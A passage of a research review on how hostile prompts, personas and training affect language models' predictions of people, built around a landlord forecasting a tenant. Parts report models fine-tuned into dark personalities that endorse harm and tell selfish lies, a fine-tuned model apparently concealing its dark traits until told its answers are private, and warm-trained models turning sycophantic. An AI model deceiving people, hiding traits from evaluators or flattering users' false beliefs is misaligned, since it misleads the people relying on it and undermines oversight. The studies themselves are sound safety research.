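Other researchers doubt that such corrections do much. In an experiment reported in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023), corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) pooled 67 statistical tests from eight papers and found only weak evidence that corrections work. In its own experiments with 2,846 people, changing what participants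 believed about the other party had no consistent effect on animosity or support for violence.

This dispute is about whether more accurate beliefs make people less hostile, which matters less for prediction. Someone who learns that few opponents support violence can predict them more accurately and still dislike them as much as before. Similarly, a model could keep a hostile tone and still make good forecasts if the prompt gave it accurate facts. But Druckman's result suggests that competing information in the prompt could interfere. If a prompt gives the true rate of evasion and then warns that tenants lie, the warning might cancel the benefit of the true rate.

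Dias and colleagues also surveyed 9,810 people repeatedly and found that their beliefs about the other party changed a lot between surveys. They conclude that people hold these beliefs weakly. This instability adds random error to a forecaster's predictions, on top of the bias.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately 500 partisans predicted a typical opposing-party member's answers to six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Republicans' answers averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale, which is moderately supportive, but Democrats expected them to be opposed. Republicans' predictions about Democrats were much more accurate.

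The participants then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Their predictions became 0.39 points more accurate on average, and the Democrats improved most. The chatbot was more extreme than real partisans, but the one Democrats talked to was still closer to the truth than their own guesses. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that conversations with more information contradicting the stereotype produced larger corrections, which suggests that the content helped.

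### When rivalry makes people pay attention

Rivalry can also make people think harder about someone. *Interpersonal Competition Can Cause Individuating Processes*, a 1990 paper by the psychologists Janet Ruscher and Susan Fiske, compared people who expected to compete against a particular person with people whose results didn't depend on the other person. The competitors paid more attention to information that contradicted their expectations of their opponent. A competitor has a reason to notice what a stereotype leaves out, because it might affect who wins.

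Thinking about an opponent's mind can also help. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky et al., 2008) studied negotiations in which the two sides could reach a good deal only by discovering each other's unstated interests. Negotiators told to consider what the other side was thinking found such deals more often. Imagining what the other side was feeling helped less and sometimes hurt.

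These findings fit with the ones on partisans if competition affects judgments of groups and individuals differently. Someone guessing what a rival party thinks has little to go on apart from the rivalry, while someone about to face a single opponent has a reason to study any information available about them. The manager, who has the tenant's record, is in the second position. A manager preparing to negotiate with her might notice her two quick replies more readily than one who sees her as just another bad debt.

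However, the evidence for better predictions is indirect. People can pay attention to unexpected facts and still misinterpret them, and negotiators can get a good deal without accurately guessing the other side's thoughts. Negotiators can also ask questions and watch the reaction. This may explain why taking an opponent's perspective helped them even though Eyal and colleagues found that imagining someone's perspective generally doesn't improve accuracy. A model that receives one prompt and returns one probability can't ask questions or watch reactions.

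It is also unclear whether rivalry would help a model predict people. People skim details about those who don't matter to them, and competition gives them a reason to pay attention. A model processes the whole prompt whether or not the tenant is an opponent, and it has nothing to win. The wording might still affect which details influence the answer. If so, "You are about to negotiate with this tenant. What does she want, and what would she refuse?" seems more likely to help than "Tenants in arrears lie," because it directs the model to her situation without telling it what to conclude.

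### Language models as lie detectors

Lie-detection experiments come closest to showing how expecting deceit affects a model's judgments, because the researchers know who was lying. In the older experiments, models judged too many messages to be true. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports that people judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, compared with 67% to 99% for models. GPT-4 also didn't raise the possibility of deception unless the prompt asked about it. Newer models similarly give charitable interpretations of whistleblowers' motives.

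Trusting people is often sensible. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people usually believe others because most people are honest most of the time. In signal detection terms, when liars are rare, it makes sense to set a high threshold and require strong evidence before calling someone a liar.

The setting can change whether a model tends to judge people as honest or lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model, judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. When people talked about their feelings toward friends, the model judged 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. When an interviewer questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.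 *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths.

These figures are enough to roughly calculate the model's sensitivity and threshold. A hit is a lie that the model labels as a lie. The first row assumes that half of the people talking about friends were lying.

| Setting | Lies judged correctly | Truths judged correctly | d′ | c |
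|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about friends | about 36% | about 79% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Questioning about cheating | 85.8% | 19.5% | 0.21 | −0.97 |

The threshold moved by about 1.6 standard deviations, while sensitivity was low in both settings. The people and their lies differed between the settings, which alone may explain the small difference in sensitivity, but the reversal of the threshold is much too large to explain that way. An interview about cheating implies that someone may have cheated, and the model seems to have treated the accusation as strong evidence against whoever was answering. A manager's warning that tenants lie could have the same effect.

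The model did worst where people do well. On interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, suggests that it struggled because rare lies are harder to spot. The arithmetic points to a simpler explanation:

> accuracy = share lying × lies judged correctly + share honest × truths judged correctly

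With the rates from the table, the model would be right 53% of the time if half of the people were lying, but only 26% of the time if one in ten were. Its accuracy would drop because it calls most honest people liars and there would be more honest people, not because it judged each person less well. Accuracy would fall to 15.9% if the model were right about honest people even less often.

Markowitz and Levine also had the model play different characters, an FBI analyst in some studies and a first-year college student in others. Cohen reports that these personas changed how readily the model trusted people but did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. The FBI role suggests that someone may be lying, so this is close to a test of a suspicious prompt, though an analyst isn't necessarily hostile. The result resembles that of the police training studies, which found a change in threshold but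 not in sensitivity.

Models that reason before they answer may need to be more suspicious of people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that these models believed people less often than other models did, but still more often than humans do. Several advanced models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, judged truths well and lies poorly. The paper calls this sycophantic, meaning that the models tend to please rather than challenge. A high threshold for calling a statement a lie would produce the same pattern, whatever the reason for the threshold. Warning such a model that people may be lying would probably help it catch more lies, and might make it more accurate overall where lying is common.

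These results don't show how current models behave, since current models are far more capable. But recent models still respond to doubts about a person's honesty, as they did with the stigmatizing medical notes.

The lie-detection studies also can't rule out that suspicion lowers sensitivity. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already close to guessing, so a suspicious persona could hardly lower its sensitivity further. The police studies have the same weakness, since people in general detect lies only about 54% of the time. A warning could halve the sensitivity of a model that predicts tenants well, say from about 2 under a neutral prompt to about 1, and experiments on judges who were almost guessing couldn't have shown a drop that large.

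## What happens when a model is told to play a hostile character

A manager can go further than a warning and give the model a hostile character to play. The character can be the person making the forecast, as in "You are a ruthless landlord who despises tenants," or the person the manager wants to forecast, as in "You are a tenant who will exploit any payment plan." Red-team personas are of the second kind. A model playing the ruthless landlord may misread an ordinary tenant. If it plays the scheming tenant badly, it will mislead the manager about schemers, even if it reads ordinary tenants well.

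Researchers have tried both arrangements, but they have rarely scored the answers against what real people did.

### Dark personalities and what other people know

In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) gave five language models eight personalities and measured how well they inferred what other people know and believe. Five were the Big Five traits that psychologists most often use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other three were the "dark triad" of narcissism (self-importance), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for personal gain) and psychopathy (callousness without remorse). Each prompt described a person and asked the model to imagine being them. The Machiavellian uses "deception or flattery" and exploits others, while the psychopath is mean and cynical about other people.

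The questions concerned written conversations in which someone misses a part. In one, Gianna leaves to change her clothes while Javier and Sara go on talking about training their pets. The models did three tasks:

- information access: say whether a character knows a piece of information (3,571 yes-or-no questions)
- answerability: say whether a character could answer a given question correctly (3,571 yes-or-no questions)
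- belief understanding: choose what a character believes (993 multiple-choice questions)

The table shows each model's score out of 100 without a personality, and how many points it gained or lost with two of the dark personalities. Belief scores are the percentage of correct answers. The other scores are weighted F1, which penalizes a model for using either answer too often or too rarely.

| Task and personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | Falcon 7B |
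|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information access, none | 59.8 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 40.3 | 62.4 |
| Machiavellianism | +5.0 | +6.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Psychopathy | +1.8 | +7.0 | −1.3 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| Answerability, none | 61.9 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 50.7 | 44.5 |
| Machiavellianism | −3.1 | −33.0 | −9.1 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Psychopathy | −3.2 | −27.8 | −8.1 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Belief understanding, none | 9.6 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 47.5 |
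| Machiavellianism | +6.2 | +4.1 | +2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Psychopathy | +2.0 | +2.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

In Tan and colleagues' results, psychopathy and Machiavellianism raised scores more often than they lowered them. Of the 30 changes, 16 are gains, 11 are losses and three are zero. No belief score fell. This contradicts their conclusion that the two traits lowered scores on all the tasks. The losses are mostly on answerability, where the average loss is only 2 to 3 points without Llama 2. In the paper's text, they also mistakenly attribute Llama 2's gains of 6.3 and 4.1 points to Mistral and GPT-3.5.

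Pleasant characters could lower scores as much as dark ones. All eight personalities lowered GPT-3.5's answerability score, and conscientiousness lowered it most, by 6.7 points. Tan and colleagues also told the models that they were good at seeing other people's points of view. This lowered GPT-3.5's score on the same task by 3.4 points, about as much as each dark personality did. That model seems to have done worse because it was playing a character at all.

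### A score worse than guessing

Llama 2's largest drop was on answerability, where it scored 21.6 when told to play a Machiavellian. This is strange because random yes-or-no guessing would score about 50, so a model that had only lost track of who knew what should have fallen toward 50.

One possibility is that the model began giving the same answer to almost every question. Suppose it always says "no," and "no" is correct for a share p of the questions. The F1 for "no" is then 2p ÷ (1 + p), the F1 for "yes" is zero, and weighting each by how common it is gives:

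> score = 100 × 2p² ÷ (1 + p)

If "no" were correct 39% of the time, this model would score about 22. In signal detection terms, an extreme threshold could therefore explain the loss, whether or not the model's sensitivity changed. The FBI persona in the lie-detection studies likewise changed how readily a model labeled people truthful without making it much more accurate.

The model may also have been lying in character. The Machiavellian description mentions lying to people, so a model playing that role might deliberately give wrong answers. Lying can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 2's score fell by 21.8 points with the narcissism description, which doesn't mention deceit. The published scores don't show how often each model answered "yes," so they can't be used to separate these possibilities.

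The gains are also uncertain evidence, because GPT-3.5's higher score with a Machiavellian personality may not reflect a better understanding of other minds. Without a personality, it got only 9.6% of the belief questions right, far fewer than random guessing would. Tan and colleagues note that models often answer as if every character had heard the whole conversation, and anything that disrupts this pattern could raise the score.

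Tan and colleagues see a parallel with human psychology, but their models' results fit it poorly. In the human research they cite, psychopathy is associated with being worse at inferring mental states, narcissism with being better, and Machiavellianism with mixed results. In the models, psychopathy raised most of the belief scores and narcissism caused one of the largest drops.

### Did the models take on the characters?

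Tan and colleagues checked the personalities with a 120-item questionnaire. GPT-3.5's answers followed the prompts best. Falcon's answers hardly changed, so its small changes on the three tasks may only mean that it was not playing the characters. The questionnaire measures the Big Five traits, so it could not directly confirm that any model had become Machiavellian or psychopathic.

Even a convincing questionnaire result would leave doubt about how a model behaves. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites several studies in which models' descriptions of their own personalities did not match how they acted. It also cites a finding that the story around a task explains several times more of the variation in behavior than the persona does.

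The wording of the dark prompts is another weakness. Tan and colleagues tested alternative descriptions only for the Big Five and only with Mistral, whose scores changed by at most 1.6 points. Each dark trait had a single description that covered several characteristics. The psychopathy description combines cynicism about people with a taste for danger and trouble with the law, and only the cynicism seems likely to affect a forecast about a tenant.

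The experiment also tested something narrower than predicting people. Each answer follows logically from the conversation, since Gianna can't know what Javier and Sara said while she was away, but logic alone can't determine whether a tenant will answer an email. The models were weak even at the time, as GPT-4 had scored 85.9 on answerability and 73.3% on belief understanding in 2023 without a persona. The results show that a hostile character could badly disrupt some old models, but they give little indication of how it would affect a current one.

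### Villains who shout

Red-team personas depend on how well a model can play a hostile person. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Moral RolePlay, a set of 800 portrayals of fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels range from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. The researchers gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to portray the character as an expert actor would.

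Other language models then looked for moments when the performance didn't fit the profile, and gave each one a deduction from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The deductions went into this formula:

> fidelity = 5 − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction + 0.15 × turns spoken

The last term compensates for longer conversations, which give a character more chances to lapse. A character who spoke ten times and had two lapses, rated 4 and 3, would score 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.6.

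Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so models already had trouble playing ordinary selfishness. Seven models that could answer with or without extended reasoning averaged 2.57 for villains with it and 2.59 without, so it didn't help.

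Yi and colleagues report that models playing villains often replaced manipulation with crude aggression, which is their most useful finding for predicting opponents. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other as one tries to talk her way into the other's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, which had the best average score for playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations that was much closer to the characters.

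The researchers blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful, for models' difficulty playing hostile characters. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they compared different models rather than the same model before and after safety training. Negative traits drew larger average penalties (3.41) than positive ones (3.16). But "loyal" drew larger penalties than "manipulative" or "cruel" at every moral level where the published figures allow a comparison, so the badness of a trait doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

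The ratings may also be unreliable, because a rater that doesn't recognize a villain's charm as a trick can judge it out of character. If language models represent malice only weakly, as Wu and Shi found with Gemma, they may be bad at judging subtle villains as well as playing them.

### What this means for red-team personas

Suppose the manager asks a model to play a tenant who is determined to exploit the payment plan. The model might write furious, threatening emails, and the manager would prepare for a confrontation. But a real tenant with that aim might be charming and agree to everything. If so, the model would have predicted the wrong behavior even though it made the character hostile.

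Giving the model a specific reason for the character's hostility may work better than asking it to be ruthless. In the whistleblower story, Gemma's answers readily named malice once the employee had a grudge. For the tenant, the prompt could include her belief that the manager unfairly kept part of an earlier deposit. Nobody has tested whether this improves forecasts of a real opponent.

Better acting would not necessarily mean better predictions, either. The raters compared each performance with a profile that explicitly described the character. Someone predicting a real tenant has to work out whether she is a schemer. If she has simply run out of money, even a perfect performance of a schemer will predict her behavior badly. A poor performance could even be more realistic, because most real opponents have mixed motives, and a model that can't stay purely selfish may come closer to portraying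 them.

Models can also be too cooperative when they play rivals. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, repeat four crisis exercises that groups of students had already played. They chose economic, security and political actions for governments and other organizations. The models' explanations emphasized stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning.

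The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. The second-round choices therefore predicted the students' actions hardly better than chance.

The comparison is rough because it covers only 45 decisions in the second round, and another group of students might have chosen differently. Solopova and colleagues also didn't test a hostile persona, so they can't say whether one would have helped. They cite a nuclear crisis simulation by Payne in which advanced models playing opposing leaders deceived each other and reasoned about what the adversary believed. Models can evidently think like adversaries in some settings, so a cooperative default may reflect the exercise more than the limits of their ability.

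### Pacifists and sociopaths in a war game

One experiment varied a hostile description in a game that real people had also played. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Over two rounds, the teams chose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or deploying a new AI-enabled weapon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six people playing the same game.

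In an extra test, Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a simulated team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath." The choice made no statistically significant difference to the actions in either round for any of the three models. Differences in the players' age, gender and professional background had no significant effect either.

No real team of pacifists or sociopaths played the game, so the simulated ones can't be compared with human play. But if the description barely changed the simulated actions, it can't have made them much better or worse as predictions of what the experts did. In their main versions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

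Such extreme characters had surprisingly little effect, given that milder ones had lowered Llama 2's score by as much as 33 points. The setup may explain this. Tan and colleagues told the model that it was the callous person, while Lamparth and colleagues had one model write the parts for a whole team. The simulated players also seldom disagreed, even when prompted to, and a detailed briefing gave them the president's priorities. "Sociopath" doesn't correspond to any particular one of the 21 actions, and *Consistent but Biased* cites evidence that persona effects carry over between situations mainly when the description's words correspond to particular actions. "You never accept a first offer" might therefore change a simulated tenant's behavior more than "You are ruthless."

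The models tested in the war game are now old, and newer ones may follow character descriptions more closely. The result is still a reason not to assume that a hostile persona must have an effect.

### Difficult people in a dispute

Researchers can also check whether personality has the same effects in simulated people as in real ones. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 248 disputes in which people role-played a buyer and a seller. The buyer's order of a sports jersey for a sick nephew has gone wrong, and the two must settle issues such as a refund, an apology and the removal of bad reviews. The researchers then had pairs of models act out the same dispute, with personality profiles drawn from the range found in the human participants.

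The profiles used only the Big Five personality traits, so the closest to a hostile character is one low in agreeableness. Kwon and colleagues leave Machiavellianism for future work. The three models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Models and people differed most clearly in escalation, the rate at which someone answers a non-competitive message with a threat or an appeal to rules and rights. Lower agreeableness predicted more escalation in GPT-4o mini and Claude, but no personality trait significantly predicted how often people escalated. Less agreeable characters also got better deals in all three models, while no trait significantly predicted how well people did. A model playing a disagreeable tenant might therefore overestimate how often a real one would escalate and how hard they would bargain.

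More extraverted people used more competitive tactics, and so did more extraverted versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but neuroticism had no significant effect on acceptance in any of the models.

These comparisons are based on which effects were statistically significant, which can exaggerate the differences. Human behavior is noisy, so an effect of agreeableness could exist in people without showing up clearly in 248 conversations, while GPT-4o mini had 500 simulated ones. Kwon and colleagues also made an apology matter more to agreeable characters in the simulation, following a pattern in the human data, and this may have influenced the models' scores. The experiment compares general patterns, so it doesn't show how well a model could predict what a particular buyer would do next.

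### When the right answer is a wrong belief

A model playing a partisan has to predict what that partisan would say, even when the partisan is wrong about the other side. In More in Common's survey, Democrats guessed that 47% of Republicans thought violence against Democrats was justified, when the true figure was 13%. A model playing a typical Democrat should therefore answer 47%, which accurately reflects what Democrats believe but overstates the figure for Republicans by 34 points.

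*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce such mistakes. It compared simulated partisans with real ones on three surveys, including the one in which Moore-Berg and colleagues found that each party exaggerates the other's dislike. The simplest personas listed facts such as age, education and party. The most elaborate were long transcripts of invented life-story interviews, which a second model checked for contradictions.

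Models given only a list of facts often simulated partisans who were too mild. Real partisans rated their own party about 1.6 points more favorably than their opponents rated it. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model not trained as an assistant, produced a gap of 0.09 points from the lists and 0.70 to 0.94 points from the life stories. Mixtral 8x22B came closest to the real gap when using the life stories, at about 1.3 points.

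The lists could produce errors in either direction in simulated partisans' beliefs about the other side. Llama 3.1 70B's partisans expected the other party to be kinder than it was, while humans make the opposite mistake. Qwen2.5 72B exaggerated the human mistake, with a gap of 4.5 points for Republicans compared with a human gap of about 1.2. Life stories brought these figures to about 1.0 and 1.1.

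GPT-4o, working from expert-style notes about each life story, came close to the average hostility between the parties but made their members too alike. Kang and colleagues measured the strength of the division with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them. The published figures for one of the parties show how much spread was missing:

> spread among real partisans = 1.63 ÷ 2.21 ≈ 0.74
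>
> spread among simulated partisans = 1.26 ÷ 3.63 ≈ 0.35

The simulated partisans varied less than half as much as real ones. A model like this might describe the typical opponent reasonably well but miss the moderate ones.

With the better personas, the models reproduced people's mistakes more accurately. That is useful for studying what Democrats believe about Republicans, but not for learning about Republicans themselves. Likewise, in the tenant case, a model told to play a landlord may faithfully report what landlords believe about tenants, even if those beliefs are wrong. Kang and colleagues asked only for answers in character, so their study doesn't show whether the models could still have given the true figure out of character. Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical figures suggests that the models probably could have, since role prompts barely changed which claims a model internally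 treated as true.

Matching a group's overall behavior is also different from predicting what its individual members will do. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompts that improve agreement with individuals can worsen the match to the group's overall answers. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), adding real details about a participant barely improved predictions of that participant's behavior, with standardized effects between −0.02 and 0.02. A hostile persona could therefore make a simulated group more like a real one without improving predictions about any individual.

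### How simulated partisans change their minds

A model can give a persona believable opinions and still mispredict how those opinions would change. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared simulated voters with 526 real ones who took part in America in One Room, a 2019 event where voters received a balanced briefing on five policy areas. Before and after the event, the voters rated statements about their political opponents from 0 to 10, such as that "those people" weren't thinking clearly. The models answered as the same voters, using 13 demographic facts about each, and read the same briefing.

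| | Change in hostility toward opponents |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 had no instruction to be hostile, but its simulated voters became more hostile after reading the briefing, while real voters became slightly less hostile. Claude, Gemini and Llama predicted the right direction but made the change five to seven times too large. Any of these models would have badly misled an organization that used it to predict the effect of a public information campaign.

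Wali and Tayyab think the models follow a stereotype of each voter instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1's simulated independents don't fit this explanation well. They became more hostile (+0.69) than its Democrats (+0.37) or Republicans (+0.41), although independents have no opposing party and should be the least affected by a partisan stereotype.

Another result suggests that some of the change in hostility had nothing to do with politics. Putting a long neutral text before the question, made up of articles about pasta, gardening and chess, lowered the simulated voters' hostility by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Compared with these articles, the political briefing raised GPT-5.1's hostility by 1.25 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.61.

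The real voters had also met for organized discussions, while the models in the main test only read the briefing, which may explain some of the mismatch. But that difference can't easily explain why models given identical text moved in opposite directions, so a hostile reaction from one model's persona is weak evidence about how people would react.

### Predicting people under manipulation

The hostility can also be in the situation a model observes rather than in a character it plays. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), models predicted how much real people's beliefs changed after conversations with a chatbot, some of which were manipulative. For three of the four models, accuracy didn't differ significantly between manipulative and other conversations.

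GPT-4o did best when the chatbot tailored its arguments to the person and had a harmful aim, with a correlation of 0.54 between predicted and actual change. All four models did worst when the chatbot tailored its arguments but had a good aim, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34. The paper suggests that obvious persuasion is easier to predict than subtle persuasion. These models had to recognize hostility toward a person without adopting it, so the results don't show what would happen if the predictor were also told to despise the person being manipulated.

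## What happens when hostility or coldness is trained into a model

Suppose a property company fine-tunes a model on years of contemptuous messages about tenants, and the manager then asks it about the tenant in neutral words. If the hostility came only from the ruthless-landlord prompt, the manager could ask for a second forecast with the role set aside. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the contempt may affect every answer, even when the manager asks for an honest one. To find out whether the training made the model's forecasts less accurate, the manager would have to compare them with the original model's forecasts and with what tenants did.

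Nobody appears to have compared how well a model predicts people with and without hostile or cold training. Researchers have instead measured how this training changes a model's description of itself, its moral choices, its factual accuracy and its general ability.

### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing that feeling. A manager with only cognitive empathy could see that the tenant is embarrassed and not care. That manager might still predict her behavior well, so hostile training that removed only affective empathy wouldn't necessarily make a model's predictions worse.

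In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues looked for this pattern in people before training it into models. They gave 318 people questionnaires on empathy and on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, the three traits that Tan and colleagues put into prompts. People with darker personalities reported less affective empathy but not less cognitive empathy. People who reported more cognitive empathy tended to be slightly more narcissistic.

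The link with narcissism is fragile. Lulla and colleagues' measures predicted the narcissism of people left out of the calculation less accurately than guessing the average for everyone would have (R² = −0.09). The same method explained about half the variation in psychopathy, where low affective empathy was the main predictor.

The questionnaire also relies on people's own reports of how well they read others, without checking them. Testing accuracy requires a comparison like the one Simon and Gutsell made between listeners' ratings and the speakers' own.

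### Training on 36 questionnaire answers

Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on answers to personality questionnaires. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items, each a statement with the answer a very Machiavellian person would choose, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree." The training did not include the empathy questions, moral dilemmas or lying game that the researchers used afterward.

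The table shows averages across the seven models. In the lying game, a lie earned the model more and cost another player.

| Measure | Original | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Affective dissonance (1 to 5; lower means more pleasure at others' pain) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Endorses harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
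| Endorses harm without that excuse | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The models' affective empathy fell sharply, while their cognitive empathy stayed level or rose, much as in people. But the rise may only reflect inflated self-descriptions, since a model trained to agree with grandiose statements about itself would probably also agree that it is good at reading people. Lulla and colleagues never tested the models' accuracy by asking what a particular person felt or believed and checking the answer.

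Some of the other changes may reflect damage rather than callousness. A model that answered at random would endorse harm half the time and tell 1.5 of the 3 lies, and the trained models moved toward those figures in the last two rows. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models became worse at following instructions because they had overfitted to the short training answers. But random answering can't explain why endorsement of the first kind of harm rose from 50% to about 70%, or why models trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the originals on dark traits.

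### How far to trust a model's account of itself

A model's self-reported empathy also depends on how researchers make it hostile. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B by adding to its internal activity as it answered, without changing its weights. They amplified three features, which they labeled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences. They also tried telling the model in a prompt that it was deeply Machiavellian.

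| Condition | Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | Callousness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Steered away from the dark features | 4.42 | 2.10 |
| No steering | 3.92 | 1.77 |
| Weak dark steering | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Strong dark steering | 3.50 | 3.73 |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.27 | 5.00 |

The model's self-reported cognitive empathy fell slightly with each increase in dark steering, though Berg and Lulla describe it as intact. The prompt instead raised it above the level the model reported without any hostility. At least one of these self-reports must be an inaccurate measure of the model's ability, unless a short prompt really made it better at reading people.

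Steering the model toward the dark features didn't change its choices in the lying game, whereas fine-tuning on questionnaires had increased lying. The steering did make the model endorse more harm in moral dilemmas, but steering away from the dark features also raised endorsement, from 20% to between 36% and 40%. Evidently, disturbing a model's internal activity can change its judgments even when the disturbance isn't hostile.

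A trained model may also describe itself differently when told that its answers are private. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on 598 answers from a dark personality described itself as fairly harmless under standard conditions, but reported much darker traits after a prompt said that the evaluation was for internal use and that the model could be honest. *ANCHOR* interprets this as concealment, although the prompt's reassurance may itself have invited darker answers.

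### Warm and cold training

Research on warmth does measure accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They fine-tuned five models on the warm replies. They also trained some models on a cold version of the same replies, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral.

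The models then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions included a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Others mentioned the user's mood, such as feeling down about everything.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the two models that received both kinds of training in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

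| Model and question | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, plain question | 78.5 | 73.7 | 85.4 |
| Llama 70B, user states a false belief | 71.8 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama 70B, false belief and sadness | 71.9 | 61.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen 32B, plain question | 82.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 32B, user states a false belief | 78.9 | 65.7 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 32B, false belief and sadness | 76.8 | 49.3 | 76.6 |

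Warm training raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points across all five models. Only the worse-affected models and questions reached the 10 to 30 point range given in the abstract. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

Cold training did no comparable harm. Llama 70B became more accurate on all 18 versions of the questions, by 4 to 8 points, and Qwen 32B stayed within about 1 point of its original score. (A figure caption in the 2025 version labels these numbers as changes in error rates, which would reverse the finding, but the tables show accuracy.) The 2026 version added a cold GPT-4o, which also performed about as well as the original. Comparing the warm and cold versions of GPT-4o is less reliable because they had different training settings.

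This is the best evidence against the idea that a lack of warmth alone harms a model's judgment, but it is limited as evidence about predicting people. Naming the capital of France doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind, and a neutral style isn't the same as contempt. The warmth was also directed at the user. In the tenant case the user is the manager, so a warm model might be kinder to the manager but not to the tenant.

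If so, warmth could make a hostile manager's forecasts worse. If the manager writes "I think she'll ignore the offer," a warm model may be more likely to agree with that belief. A cold model might predict better by relying on her record. But Ibrahim has cautioned against concluding that people should ask for colder chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*.

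Prompting a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. With a warm system prompt, Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.1% to 82.5%, while Qwen 32B's fell from 82.6% to 78.5%. Testing a hostile prompt could therefore miss harm that hostile training would cause.

A company that checked a contemptuous model only with standard tests could also miss the harm done by training. All five warm models scored about the same as their originals on mathematics problems, and four did so on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The smallest, Llama 8B, fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU.

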